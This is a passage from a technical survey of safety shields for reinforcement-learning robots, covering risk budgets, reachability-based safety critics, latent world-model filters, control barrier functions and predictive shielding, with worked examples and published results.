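The Pac-Man shield took six hours to compute, as mentioned earlier. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposes online shielding, which avoids this long preparation by calculating the risks during operation.

A shield can compute risks while the robot is running, because many robots do not have to make a decision at every moment. A service robot that has entered a corridor, for example, has no choice to make until the next junction. While it drives there, the shield builds a small MDP of everything that could happen before it arrives and for a fixed number of steps afterwards, including the possible movements of other robots. The shield then computes the risk of each exit from the junction. If another robot takes a turn in the meantime, its route is no longer uncertain, and the shield can update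 the risks. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the exits that are too dangerous.

The threshold can be set by the $\delta$ rule or fixed at a value such as 1%. If no exit meets the fixed limit, the shield allows the safest one. In the Snake game described earlier, Könighofer and colleagues trained a simple learner with a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, and the learner never lost a training game to a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for a learner trained without the shield.

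Online shielding saves computing time but still limits the risk of each decision separately. If a robot makes 100 decisions and each adds an independent 1% chance of failure, its chance of failing at least once is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

A shield with a memory of the robot's past actions can handle the two shortcuts better. If the risk limit is 0.2, the shield could allow the second shortcut only if the robot skipped the first, because taking one gives a total risk of 0.19 and taking both gives 0.271. However, Heck and colleagues proved that even a perfect memory is not enough in general.

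Their theorem concerns two properties of shields. A shield is safe if every policy, once shielded, fails with probability at most $\nu$. It is maximally permissive if it never alters a policy that already meets this limit. The classical shield has both properties when $\nu = 0$. For every $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a five-state MDP in which no shield can have both.

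Take a limit of 0.5. The quadruped enters the left room or the right room, each with probability 0.5, and it has no influence over which. In each room the direct route goes through a glass cabinet, and a detour avoids it. Three policies matter:

| Policy | In the left room | In the right room | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | direct route | detour | 0.5 |
| B | detour | direct route | 0.5 |
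| C | direct route | direct route | 1 |

A maximally permissive shield must leave A and B unchanged, and a safe shield must change C. Suppose the robot is in the left room and its policy proposes the direct route. The policy could be A or C, and the robot's history is the same under both. Blocking the route would interfere with A, so the shield has to allow it. The shield also has to allow the direct route in the right room, because blocking it would interfere with B. It therefore never changes C, even though C breaks a cabinet every time.

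A shield that allows a small probability of failure has too little information to enforce that limit. The failure probability is an average over everything that could have happened from the start, including events in the room the robot did not enter. The shield has only the record of one run, which does not include what the policy would have done in the other room. A limit of zero avoids this problem because every branch must then be free of risk on its own, so the shield can check each one separately.

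### Assuming the best or the worst

Heck and colleagues next built shields that keep one of the two properties and weaken the other. In the example of the two shortcuts with a limit of 0.2, suppose the policy tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the first. Its total risk is $0.5 \times 0.19 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.145$ if it behaves as safely as possible afterwards, and $0.5 \times 0.271 + 0.5 \times 0.19 = 0.2305$ if it behaves as dangerously as possible.

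The optimistic shield allows the coin toss because the best case is below 0.2, but the pessimistic shield blocks it because the worst case is above 0.2. If the policy skips the first shortcut, the worst case falls to 0.19 and the pessimistic shield allows the second shortcut.

In practice, the optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the policy has taken, and allows a new choice as long as

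$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k \left( Q_{\min}(s_k, d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k) \right) \leq \nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$$

Here $d_k$ is the policy's choice at step $k$, which may be a random mixture of actions, and $p_k$ is the probability of the history up to that step. The weight $p_k$ is needed because a risky choice in a rare situation adds little to the overall risk. For the coin toss, the left side is $0.145 - 0.1 = 0.045$ and the right side is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. Once a choice would exceed the budget, the shield allows only the safest actions. The pessimistic shield keeps a similar tally using the maximal failure probability, and credits the policy for each choice that lowers it.

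The optimistic shield never alters a policy that meets the limit, but it is not safe. It guarantees only that the choices along any single run could have come from a safe policy. In the two-room example, the direct route in either room adds $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ to the running total, which equals the budget, so policy C passes. The pessimistic shield is safe, and it intervenes only if the choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy. That condition is easy to meet, so the shield intervenes often. It blocks the direct route in both rooms, although the limit allows it in one.

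A saturated shield is safe and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. One saturated shield allows the direct route only in the left room, and another only in the right. A third might allow it with probability up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right. None of the three allows everything that either of the others allows, so a designer has to decide which risks are worth taking. Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit, but their proof does not provide a general algorithm for finding one.

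### Building a shield from observed behaviour

They can, however, approach a saturated shield step by step. Their offline construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and works through a log of earlier runs. Each entry records a history and the choice the policy made next. The program provisionally allows that choice, computes the highest failure probability any policy could reach under the changed shield, and keeps the change if the result is within the limit. The finished shield depends on the order of the entries. If the direct route through the left room comes first in the log, the program allows it and then has to reject the direct route through the right room. The finished shield agrees with some saturated shield on every entry.

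The online construction, which is a different method from online shielding, needs no log. The shield blocks a risky choice the first time the policy proposes it, and after the episode the program checks whether to allow that choice from then on. Updating the shield during the episode would be unsafe. The program would add the left-hand route if chance sent the robot left and the right-hand route if chance sent it right. Either shield is safe by itself, but policy C would break a cabinet whichever way the robot went.

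A memoryless version decides from the current state alone. It can generalise from less data, because a choice it accepts once in a given state remains acceptable whenever the robot returns to that state.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four simulated problems with between 15 and about 87,000 states. The table below shows results for policies that pursue reward without regard to safety, with a limit of 0.2. Each cell gives the percentage of actions the shield allowed, with the failure probability in brackets.

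| Shield | Slippery corridor | Power management | Drone, smaller grid | Drone, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (0.125) | 100% (0.479) | 100% (0.240) | 100% (0.912) |
| Classical | 2.0% (0) | 77.1% (0) | 20.7% (0) | 16.0% (0) |
| Additive δ-shield | 73.5% (0.125) | 100% (0.479) | 100% (0.240) | 91.5% (0.139) |
| Online construction | 93.6% (0.125) | 87.0% (0.062) | 53.8% (0.160) | 73.3% (0.197) |
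| Offline construction | 96.8% (0.125) | 90.8% (0.097) | 65.6% (0.200) | 74.3% (0.200) |
| Memoryless | 73.5% (0.125) | 92.4% (0.155) | 23.9% (0.054) | 16.0% (0) |

The additive δ-shield broke the limit on two of the four problems, where it let every action through. On the larger drone problem, it allowed more actions than any of the guaranteed shields and stayed within the limit, although its design did not guarantee that it would. The pessimistic shield performed almost identically to the classical one on every problem. The optimistic shield let the failure probability on the larger drone problem rise to 0.586.

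The new shields need more computation, though not a prohibitive amount. On one processor core, the classical shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 actions per second, including simulation time, and the online construction handled 700 to 1,800. The online construction used up to about 430 megabytes of memory, compared with about 10 for the classical shield. Long episodes add the most computation. On the smaller drone problem, the rate fell from 2,200 to 300 actions per second when the episodes grew from 10 steps to 200.

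The amount of data needed is a more serious obstacle. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps. But with a random policy on the smaller drone problem, the offline and online shields were no more permissive than the classical one, probably because random movements seldom repeat a history. A walking robot has continuous joint angles, so it would never repeat a history exactly. To use these shields on our quadruped, an engineer would have to treat similar histories as the same and then show that the guarantee still holds.

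### Making the policy budget its risk

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues supply the missing information in another way, by requiring the policy to plan its risks in advance. The robot carries a number $q$, the highest failure probability it is still allowed, which starts at the overall limit. Along with each action, the policy assigns a budget $q(s')$ to every state that could come next. The shield accepts the combination if

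$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, q(s') \leq q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q(s') \geq \bar{V}(s') \text{ for every } s'$$

where $\bar{V}$ is the upper estimate of the minimal failure probability from interval iteration. The average budget may not exceed the current one, and no state may receive less than the robot needs to continue from there. The policy may also choose a random mixture of actions, in which case the first condition applies to the average over the mixture.

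In the example with two rooms, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5. The policy can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which permits the direct route only on the left. It can also do the reverse, or assign 0.5 to each room and take the direct route half the time. It cannot assign 1 to both, because the average would exceed 0.5. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which covers shields that receive only the robot's history and proposed choice, because this shield also receives a commitment about the room the robot will not enter. However, the policy has to produce these budgets, so an engineer cannot simply attach the shield to a finished policy.

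Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that any policy that obeys these conditions and acts on the current state and budget keeps its total failure probability within the limit. The expected budget never rises, and every failure state must have a budget of 1, so the probability of reaching a failure state cannot exceed the starting budget. They also proved that, if $\bar{V}$ is exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as any policy that meets the limit. With an approximate $\bar{V}$, the reward approaches this optimum as the estimate improves, provided that some policy has a failure probability strictly below the limit.

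They trained PPO with this shield in six simulated environments, with limits of 0.1% to 5% on the probability of failure. The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than two standard algorithms for constrained MDPs. Its main weakness was that it learned slowly. When the agent had to cross a bridge over lava, unshielded PPO immediately learned to go straight ahead, while the shielded learner took much longer to find the safe way across. The largest environment, a version of Pac-Man, had more than 100,000 states even after the researchers left the coins out of the safety model.

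*RECREG* (2026) uses a simpler budget. It gives each step $t$ an allowance $\epsilon_t$, and lets the policy act only if the backup policy could then keep the remaining failure probability below $\epsilon_t$. If the backup policy meets the overall limit $\epsilon$ from the start, and the allowances add up to at most $\epsilon$, the whole run fails with probability at most $\epsilon$. This follows because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The rule becomes strict in long runs, since a total of 0.1 spread evenly over 1,000 steps leaves only 0.0001 for each.

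Both proofs need a reliable value for the risk that remains after an action. *ProSh* (2025) also attaches a risk budget to each state, but replaces the known model with a critic that learns to estimate this risk. Its guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the critic's estimates are, and its theory covers only deterministic environments.

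## Shields that learn how close the robot is to failure

The shields described so far keep a separate entry for every state, which is impossible for a robot that has continuous joint angles and speeds or sees only camera images. Engineers can instead train a neural network to estimate how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The shield intervenes if the network predicts that the robot will come too close to a collision. The estimated quantity comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a control-theory method for finding the states from which failure is unavoidable.

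### The closest approach

The method starts from a margin function $g(s)$ like the one mentioned earlier. Papers differ on its sign. Here $g$ is the negative of the distance to the nearest obstacle, so higher values are more dangerous: $g = -30$ means the obstacle is 30 centimetres away, and $g \geq 0$ means contact.

The value of a state is the worst margin on the robot's future path, if the robot follows the policy that keeps this worst margin as low as possible:

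$$V(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t \geq 0} g(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

Suppose our quadruped is walking straight at a wall at 30 centimetres per time step. Braking takes 10 centimetres per step off its speed before each move, so it travels 20 centimetres, then 10, then stops. If it starts braking 50 centimetres from the wall, it stops 20 centimetres short, and the value is −20. If it starts 25 centimetres away, braking would bring it to rest 5 centimetres past the wall's surface, so the value is +5 and a collision is unavoidable. With deterministic dynamics, the states with $V < 0$ form the viability kernel described earlier, the set of states from which the robot can stay safe forever.

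The full theory also allows for disturbances, such as a shove. In the version from *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an opponent chooses the disturbance that brings the robot closest to failure, much as the environment did in the water-tank game.

Engineers traditionally compute the value by solving a differential equation on a grid of states. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, put the practical limit at about five dimensions. With 100 grid points per dimension, a five-dimensional grid needs 10 billion points, and a quadruped's state has many more dimensions.

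### Learning the value by trial and error

The worst moment on a path is either now or later, so the value satisfies

$$V(s) = \max\{g(s),\ \min_a V(s')\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. This resembles the equations that reinforcement learning algorithms solve by repeated updates, but it can have wrong solutions. Take a robot parked 20 centimetres from the wall, whose safest action is to stay there. Its value should be −20. But the equation then reads $V = \max\{-20, V\}$, which any number from −20 upwards satisfies. A network that starts with a guess of +100 will never correct it.

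Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by adding a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, g(s) + \gamma \max\{g(s),\ \min_a V(s')\}$$

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ the run ends and only the present margin counts, which gives the first term. Otherwise the worse of the present and future margins counts, which gives the second. For the parked robot with $\gamma = 0.8$, a guess of +100 becomes 76, then 56.8, and approaches −20. Each update reduces the error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. This makes the update a contraction, which has exactly one solution.

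Discounting can also make an unsafe state look safe. For the robot that starts braking 25 centimetres from the wall, the margins along the path are −25, −5, +5 and +5. With $\gamma = 0.8$, working backwards gives a value of $0.2 \times (-5) + 0.8 \times 5 = 3$ at the second state and $0.2 \times (-25) + 0.8 \times 3 = -2.6$ at the first. Because this last value is negative, the first state is classified as safe even though the robot will hit the wall.

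| Discount factor | Value 25 cm from the wall | Value one step later, 5 cm from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −2.6 | +3.0 |
| 0.9 | +1.1 | +4.0 |
| 0.99 | +4.6 | +4.9 |
| 1 (no discount) | +5.0 | +5.0 |

Discounting can only make a state look safer than it is, because it mixes in the present margin, which is never worse than the worst one. Engineers therefore raise the discount factor $\gamma$ towards 1 during training, which they call annealing. Hsu and colleagues started at 0.8. A low discount factor removes bad guesses quickly. Shrinking an error a hundredfold takes at most 21 updates of every state at 0.8, but can take 459 at 0.99. Raising $\gamma$ later then moves the boundary between safe and unsafe states to the right place.

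Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against exact and numerical solutions, and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the way the discount is introduced as ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes an equation that includes a discount without moving the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

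Chen and colleagues raise a more practical objection: each update passes information back by only one step, so information about a collision takes 50 rounds of updates to reach a state 50 steps earlier, and errors in the network's estimates are passed back too. Their method looks ahead over a random number of steps, 100 on average at their main setting, and takes the worst margin observed along the way. It only sometimes uses the network's estimate of what comes afterwards, and does so less often after longer look-aheads. On simulated and real humanoid robots, it located the boundary of the safe set and estimated the margin more accurately than one-step updates. The value it estimates describes a fixed policy rather than the safest possible behaviour, so it can be used to warn of a fall but does not supply a backup policy.

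### Turning the value into a shield

A shield has to judge actions, so it uses a safety critic $Q(s,a)$, which gives the worst future margin if the robot takes action $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The backup policy picks the action with the lowest $Q$. Hsu and colleagues' shield hands control to the backup policy when

$$Q(s, a) > v_{\text{thr}}$$

If $g$ is a distance, so is the threshold. With $v_{\text{thr}} = -10$, the shield intervenes when the robot would come within 10 centimetres of an obstacle even with the best braking. Suppose the policy keeps proposing to walk forward at 30 centimetres per step. At 70 centimetres from the wall, the shield allows the step because the robot could then brake and stop exactly 10 centimetres short. At 60 centimetres, the shield brakes because after the same step the robot could only stop right at the wall.

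Hsu and colleagues trained the critic directly on colour images. The simulator supplied the true distance to the nearest obstacle during training, but afterwards the critic needed only the camera image. It therefore has to infer that distance from the image, and it must produce the same output for two rooms that look identical from the robot's position.

### Learning from failures or from near misses

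Two earlier methods train the critic on a binary label, $c = 1$ if the robot has failed and $c = 0$ otherwise. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) introduced SQRL, whose critic estimates the probability of a future failure. The update is

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\, Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')$$

SQRL learns this critic first and then uses it to restrict policies that learn new tasks. If an action looks too risky, the policy has to sample another. *Recovery RL* (2020) instead switches control to a separate recovery policy, and before task training starts, it uses existing recordings of failures to learn where the dangers are. It outperformed all five earlier methods in each of six simulated tasks. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in simulation and 3 times better on a real robot.

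Binary labels record whether a robot crashed, but not how close it came. A quadruped that stops 1 centimetre from a cabinet gets the same label as one that stops 2 metres away. A critic trained on distances in centimetres gets −1 for the first run and −200 for the second, so it can learn which behaviour nearly caused a crash. A critic trained on binary labels can't learn this until its data include a collision. Hsu and colleagues measured up to 77% fewer violations in their second training stage with the distance-based critic.

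The risk threshold is also harder to interpret than a distance, because discounting gives later failures a lower score, just as it loosened the cost limits discussed earlier. But failures such as spilled coffee can be labelled even though they have no obvious distance.

### Checking a learned value by sampling

The proof for shields computed from a known model relied on an exact set of safe states. A neural network only approximates that set, with no guarantee. Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, points out that the learned value may differ from the safety that the learned backup policy actually achieves. For example, the critic's estimate may indicate that the robot can stop 20 centimetres from the wall when the backup policy would drive it into the wall.

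Engineers can test for this after training. In Lin and Bansal's procedure, a program draws $N$ random states from the set $S$ that the network classifies as safe, simulates the backup policy from each, and counts the failures $k$. For a chosen error probability $\beta$, it then finds a fraction $\epsilon$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} \epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \leq \beta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states in $S$ were unsafe. If this probability is at most $\beta$, then with confidence $1-\beta$, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states are unsafe. If no sample fails, the condition becomes $(1-\epsilon)^N \leq \beta$, and 688 simulations are enough to show with 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of the set is unsafe.

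Lin and Bansal derived this bound in two ways and proved that both give the same result. One derivation uses scenario optimisation, which replaces a requirement on all possible cases with one on a random sample. The other uses conformal prediction, which measures how wrong a model's predictions tend to be on held-out data. Their main example was a nine-dimensional problem in which three simulated cars had to avoid each other. Out of 3,684,118 sampled states, 731 led to a collision, so with 90% confidence at least 99.979% of the set was safe.

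If the result isn't good enough, the engineer can shrink the set of certified states. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses the sampled errors to calculate how far below zero a learned value must be before the state counts as safe. Extra caution can rule out many states, though. When Lin and Bansal accepted an assurance of 99.974% instead of 99.999%, the volume of certified states grew by almost half.

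They also retrained the network on the simulated outcomes. This helped most in a rocket-landing task with no-go zones, where only the retrained network had a usable safe region at the 99.99% level.

The percentage applies to states drawn at random, under simulated dynamics and over a limited time, with no opponent choosing the worst disturbance. The bad states may all lie in one place, and *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) shows that we can infer little about the shape of the set from covering most of the probability unless further conditions hold. A real robot also doesn't visit states at random. If the quadruped's policy often takes it close to the table, and the network's errors are concentrated there, the robot could fail far more often than 0.02% of the time.

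### Shields inside a learned world model

For many household accidents, nobody can write down a distance to failure or build an accurate simulator. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore learned both from recordings. They used a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how each action will change it. A second network, trained on labelled images, classifies latent states as failures or not, and its score replaces the margin function. They then solved the discounted safety equation using the world model's predictions, without further trials on the robot.

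The first test used a simulated car that had to steer round an obstacle, a problem for which an exact solution was available. The image-based backup policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states that the exact controller could handle safely, compared with 246 for a policy that knew the true state.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded accident, the learned value entered the unsafe range at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, after they had fallen. Each row below summarises 50 runs.

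| Shield | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL critic, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL critic, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The last shield and the first SQRL setting differ by only four runs with toppled blocks. More strikingly, SQRL performed much worse after a small change in its threshold. Both critics used the same world model and failure classifier, so the latent filter had no access to true distances and its threshold was no longer a distance in centimetres.

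Nakamura and colleagues then tested the shield on a real robot arm picking up an open bag of Skittles. The training data contained 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed spills. A policy deliberately trained to use a bad grip spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the shield and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The shield also worked with bags of a different colour and with a black cloth on the table. But it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of stiffer M&M's bag, probably because the world model had learned only how Skittles bags move. Nakamura and colleagues state that the method has no formal assurance, since the world model, the classifier and the value can all be wrong.

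Their shield protects against one fixed kind of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) removes this restriction by training on many possible constraints, so while the robot is running, a user can show it a picture of what to avoid.

Compression can also give a safe state and an unsafe one the same latent state. The shield must then either block both, which is stricter than necessary, or allow both, which is unsafe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how much unnecessary blocking this causes. It compares designs that add safety labels after training the world model with designs that use them to shape the latent states, either in the world model itself or in a separate network beside it.

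### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

World models can also wrongly predict that a robot will escape danger. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on recordings in which a car never entered a certain forbidden area. When they used it to predict what would happen if the car drove in, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A backup policy trained on such predictions may learn to head for the forbidden area.

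Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state. The networks agree where they have seen plenty of data and tend to disagree elsewhere. If $u$ measures this disagreement, the new margin is

$$\tilde{g} = \max\{g(z),\ \kappa\,(u - \epsilon)\}$$

where $z$ is the latent state, $\epsilon$ is the highest disagreement the shield tolerates, and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. An unfamiliar transition now counts as a failure, so the backup policy learns to avoid it too. The measure leaves out the randomness that each network predicts, because a noisy outcome can still be a familiar one.

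Conformal prediction uses held-out recordings to set the threshold $\epsilon$. It guarantees that, on most new runs resembling the training data, only a small fraction of steps will exceed $\epsilon$. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not limit how many unfamiliar dangers the shield will miss.

Seo and colleagues tested it in 1,000 simulated runs in which an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three.

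| Shield | Safe success | Failure | Did not finish | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with noise counted as unfamiliar | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate compared with no shield, but it overrode more than a third of the actions. Seo and colleagues had a real robot arm replay 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the plain latent filter.

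They also acknowledge that the equation averages over random outcomes. If an action is equally likely to lead to a value of −30 or +20, the average is −5, so the critic accepts the action even though it fails half the time. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's margin and adds a learned opponent that pushes the predictions towards worse but still plausible outcomes.

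Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement measure stayed low throughout the zone, and the car crashed under UNISafe, the plain latent filter and a third adaptive method.

Cao and Bansal's shield compares each prediction with what the camera shows one step later. It draws a ball around the next predicted latent state, about as large as the recent prediction errors, and uses the most dangerous value in the ball. If an error is larger than the ball, the next ball tends to grow. The ball starts at its maximum allowed size and shrinks as accurate predictions accumulate. The errors rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the shield steered it away from the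 obstacle in time. The shield would not get this warning if a robot reached the slippery zone and the obstacle in the same step.

Their theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the size of the ball, not how often the robot crashes. The bound includes a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. If the target error rate is 10% and the adjustment step is 0.05, this term adds 19 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.9 after 1,000. The theorem also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which is doubtful if those were on a dry floor and the new run is on a wet one.

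## Shields that use a barrier function or simulate an escape

A learned safety critic summarises everything that might follow an action in one number, which may be wrong. Engineers can also check actions while the robot is running with a control barrier function or a predictive shield. A control barrier function limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of a safe set. A predictive shield simulates the action followed by an escape, and allows the action only if the escape succeeds. Both methods need a model of the robot's dynamics, but not a table of every state.

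### A speed limit near danger

A barrier function $h(s)$ is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside, so its sign is opposite to that of the margin $g$ in the previous section. The robot stays in the safe set if $h$ is not falling whenever it reaches zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this condition to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s.

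That condition gives a controller no warning before the robot reaches the edge. Forbidding $h$ ever to fall would be far too strict, because a robot two metres from a table could then never come closer. The modern condition lies between the two:

$$\dot{h}(s,u) \geq -\alpha\, h(s)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, $u$ is the action and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but only slowly near the edge. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, a robot that always moves as fast as the condition allows loses 63% of its remaining margin each second and never reduces it to zero.

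The shield then finds the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed:

$$\min_{u} \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(s,u) \geq -\alpha\, h(s)$$

This is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step. It is a version of the projection described earlier, in which the barrier condition defines the allowed actions.

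Suppose a car is driving at speed $v$ towards a wall at distance $D$, and its brakes can slow it by at most $b = 5$ m/s². It needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, so a suitable barrier function is the distance left over after full braking:

$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

If the car accelerates at rate $a$, then $\dot h = -v(1 + a/b)$, so the barrier condition becomes $a \leq b(\alpha h/v - 1)$. The table shows the result for a car moving at 10 m/s, with $\alpha = 1$ per second, when the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s².

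| Distance to wall | $h$ | Highest allowed acceleration | Executed acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 22 m | 12 m | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The shield intervenes gradually, whereas a shield that switches to a backup policy would not act until the car had to brake hard. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the gradual shield intervene earlier. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it does not allow the car to accelerate at all at 30 metres.

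The designer has to choose $h$ well. If $h$ were just the distance to the wall, its rate of change would be $-v$, which braking cannot change instantly, so the quadratic program might have no solution. For more complicated robots, there is no general method for constructing $h$. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes how to learn one by adversarial training, which is explained below.

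### When the model has an error term

Suppose our quadruped controls its own speed, and $h$ is its distance from the table minus a 20-centimetre margin. The barrier condition then limits its approach speed to $\alpha h$. If a sliding rug carries the robot towards the table at up to 10 centimetres per second, the robot can drift into the margin. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the shield makes the robot retreat at 10 centimetres per second once it is 10 centimetres inside, which cancels the slide. In general, if the error in the rate of change of $h$ is at most $w$, then $h$ falls no lower than $-w/\alpha$, provided the robot can carry out the correction. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) developed the theory for perturbed dynamics in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*.

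The car at 10 m/s, 10 metres from the wall, cannot correct any further because it is already braking as hard as it can. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², it will hit the wall at about 6 m/s, even though the shield classified its state as safe.

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combined a barrier function with reinforcement learning and added an explicit error term to the model:

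$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)\,a_t + d(s_t)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the known part of the dynamics ($g$ is not the safety margin), and $d$ is the unknown error. A statistical model estimates the mean and uncertainty of $d$ from data. The shield requires $h(s_{t+1}) \geq (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$ for the worst error within $k$ standard deviations of the mean, where $\eta$ is the fraction of the margin the robot may use in one step.

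For example, if the quadruped has 50 centimetres of margin and $\eta = 0.2$, it may advance 10 centimetres. If the data suggest that it slides forward another 2 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the shield with $k = 2$ allows a command of 6 centimetres. As more data reduce the uncertainty, the shield permits longer steps.

Sometimes no available action meets the requirement. The program then allows a shortfall $\epsilon$, with a very large penalty to keep it small. If the shortfall never exceeds 1 centimetre per step, the robot can end up as much as $\epsilon/\eta = 5$ centimetres outside the safe set.

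Cheng and colleagues' theorem states that, without shortfalls, the robot stays in the safe set with probability $1-\delta$. This probability comes from the error interval, which has about 95% confidence at a single state when $k = 2$. Safety throughout a run requires the interval to hold at every state the robot visits, which can be much less likely.

The method also changes how the policy learns. If the shield keeps steering a car around an obstacle, ordinary training keeps updating a policy that would drive into the obstacle without the shield. This method adds the shield's past corrections to the policy, so the next update starts from how the car actually drove.

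In simulation, the learners balanced a pendulum using a model whose mass and length were both 40% too high. The shielded learners never left the safe range of angles, while the same algorithms without a shield left it by a wide margin during training. In a second task, the learner drove the fourth of five cars in a line. Almost every trial without a shield had a collision, even late in training, but no shielded trial did. One shielded algorithm never learned to drive efficiently but still kept a safe distance.

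A 2025 hardware test shows how much the error term can matter. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* compared three controllers on a Unitree Go2 quadruped walking a three-metre course with a slippery, sideways-sloping ramp. The robot consistently slid out of the safe area with no shield and with an ordinary barrier shield that assumed no disturbance. The third controller, a shield that allowed for random disturbances, succeeded in four of five runs. It had learned the size of these disturbances from 5,000 steps on the same course, so the result does not show how well it would work on another ramp.

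In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a Go2 robot had to pass four waypoints while avoiding a small drone. The training model assumed that the drone flew straight at constant speed, but in the test it randomly turned towards the robot. The LEAP shield had the best safety rate and left the robot closest to its final waypoint after 30 seconds. In one encounter where the robot avoided the drone with LEAP, it collided when using a shield based on reachability without an adversary.

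### Rehearsing the escape

A predictive shield does not need a formula for the safe set. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, calls a state recoverable if the backup policy can take the robot from there to a known safe condition within $N$ steps, without a failure on the way. For a walking robot, the safe condition might be standing still. At each step, model predictive shielding does the following:

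1. It simulates the policy's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches the safe condition without failing, the real robot executes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, the real robot executes the backup policy's action.

The quadruped from the previous section moves 30 centimetres per step and needs another 30 centimetres to stop. At 70 centimetres from the wall, the predictive shield, like the critic-based shield, allows another step because the simulated robot then has 40 centimetres to stop. At 55 centimetres, the same step would leave only 25 centimetres for braking, so the shield brakes at once and the robot can stop 25 centimetres from the wall.

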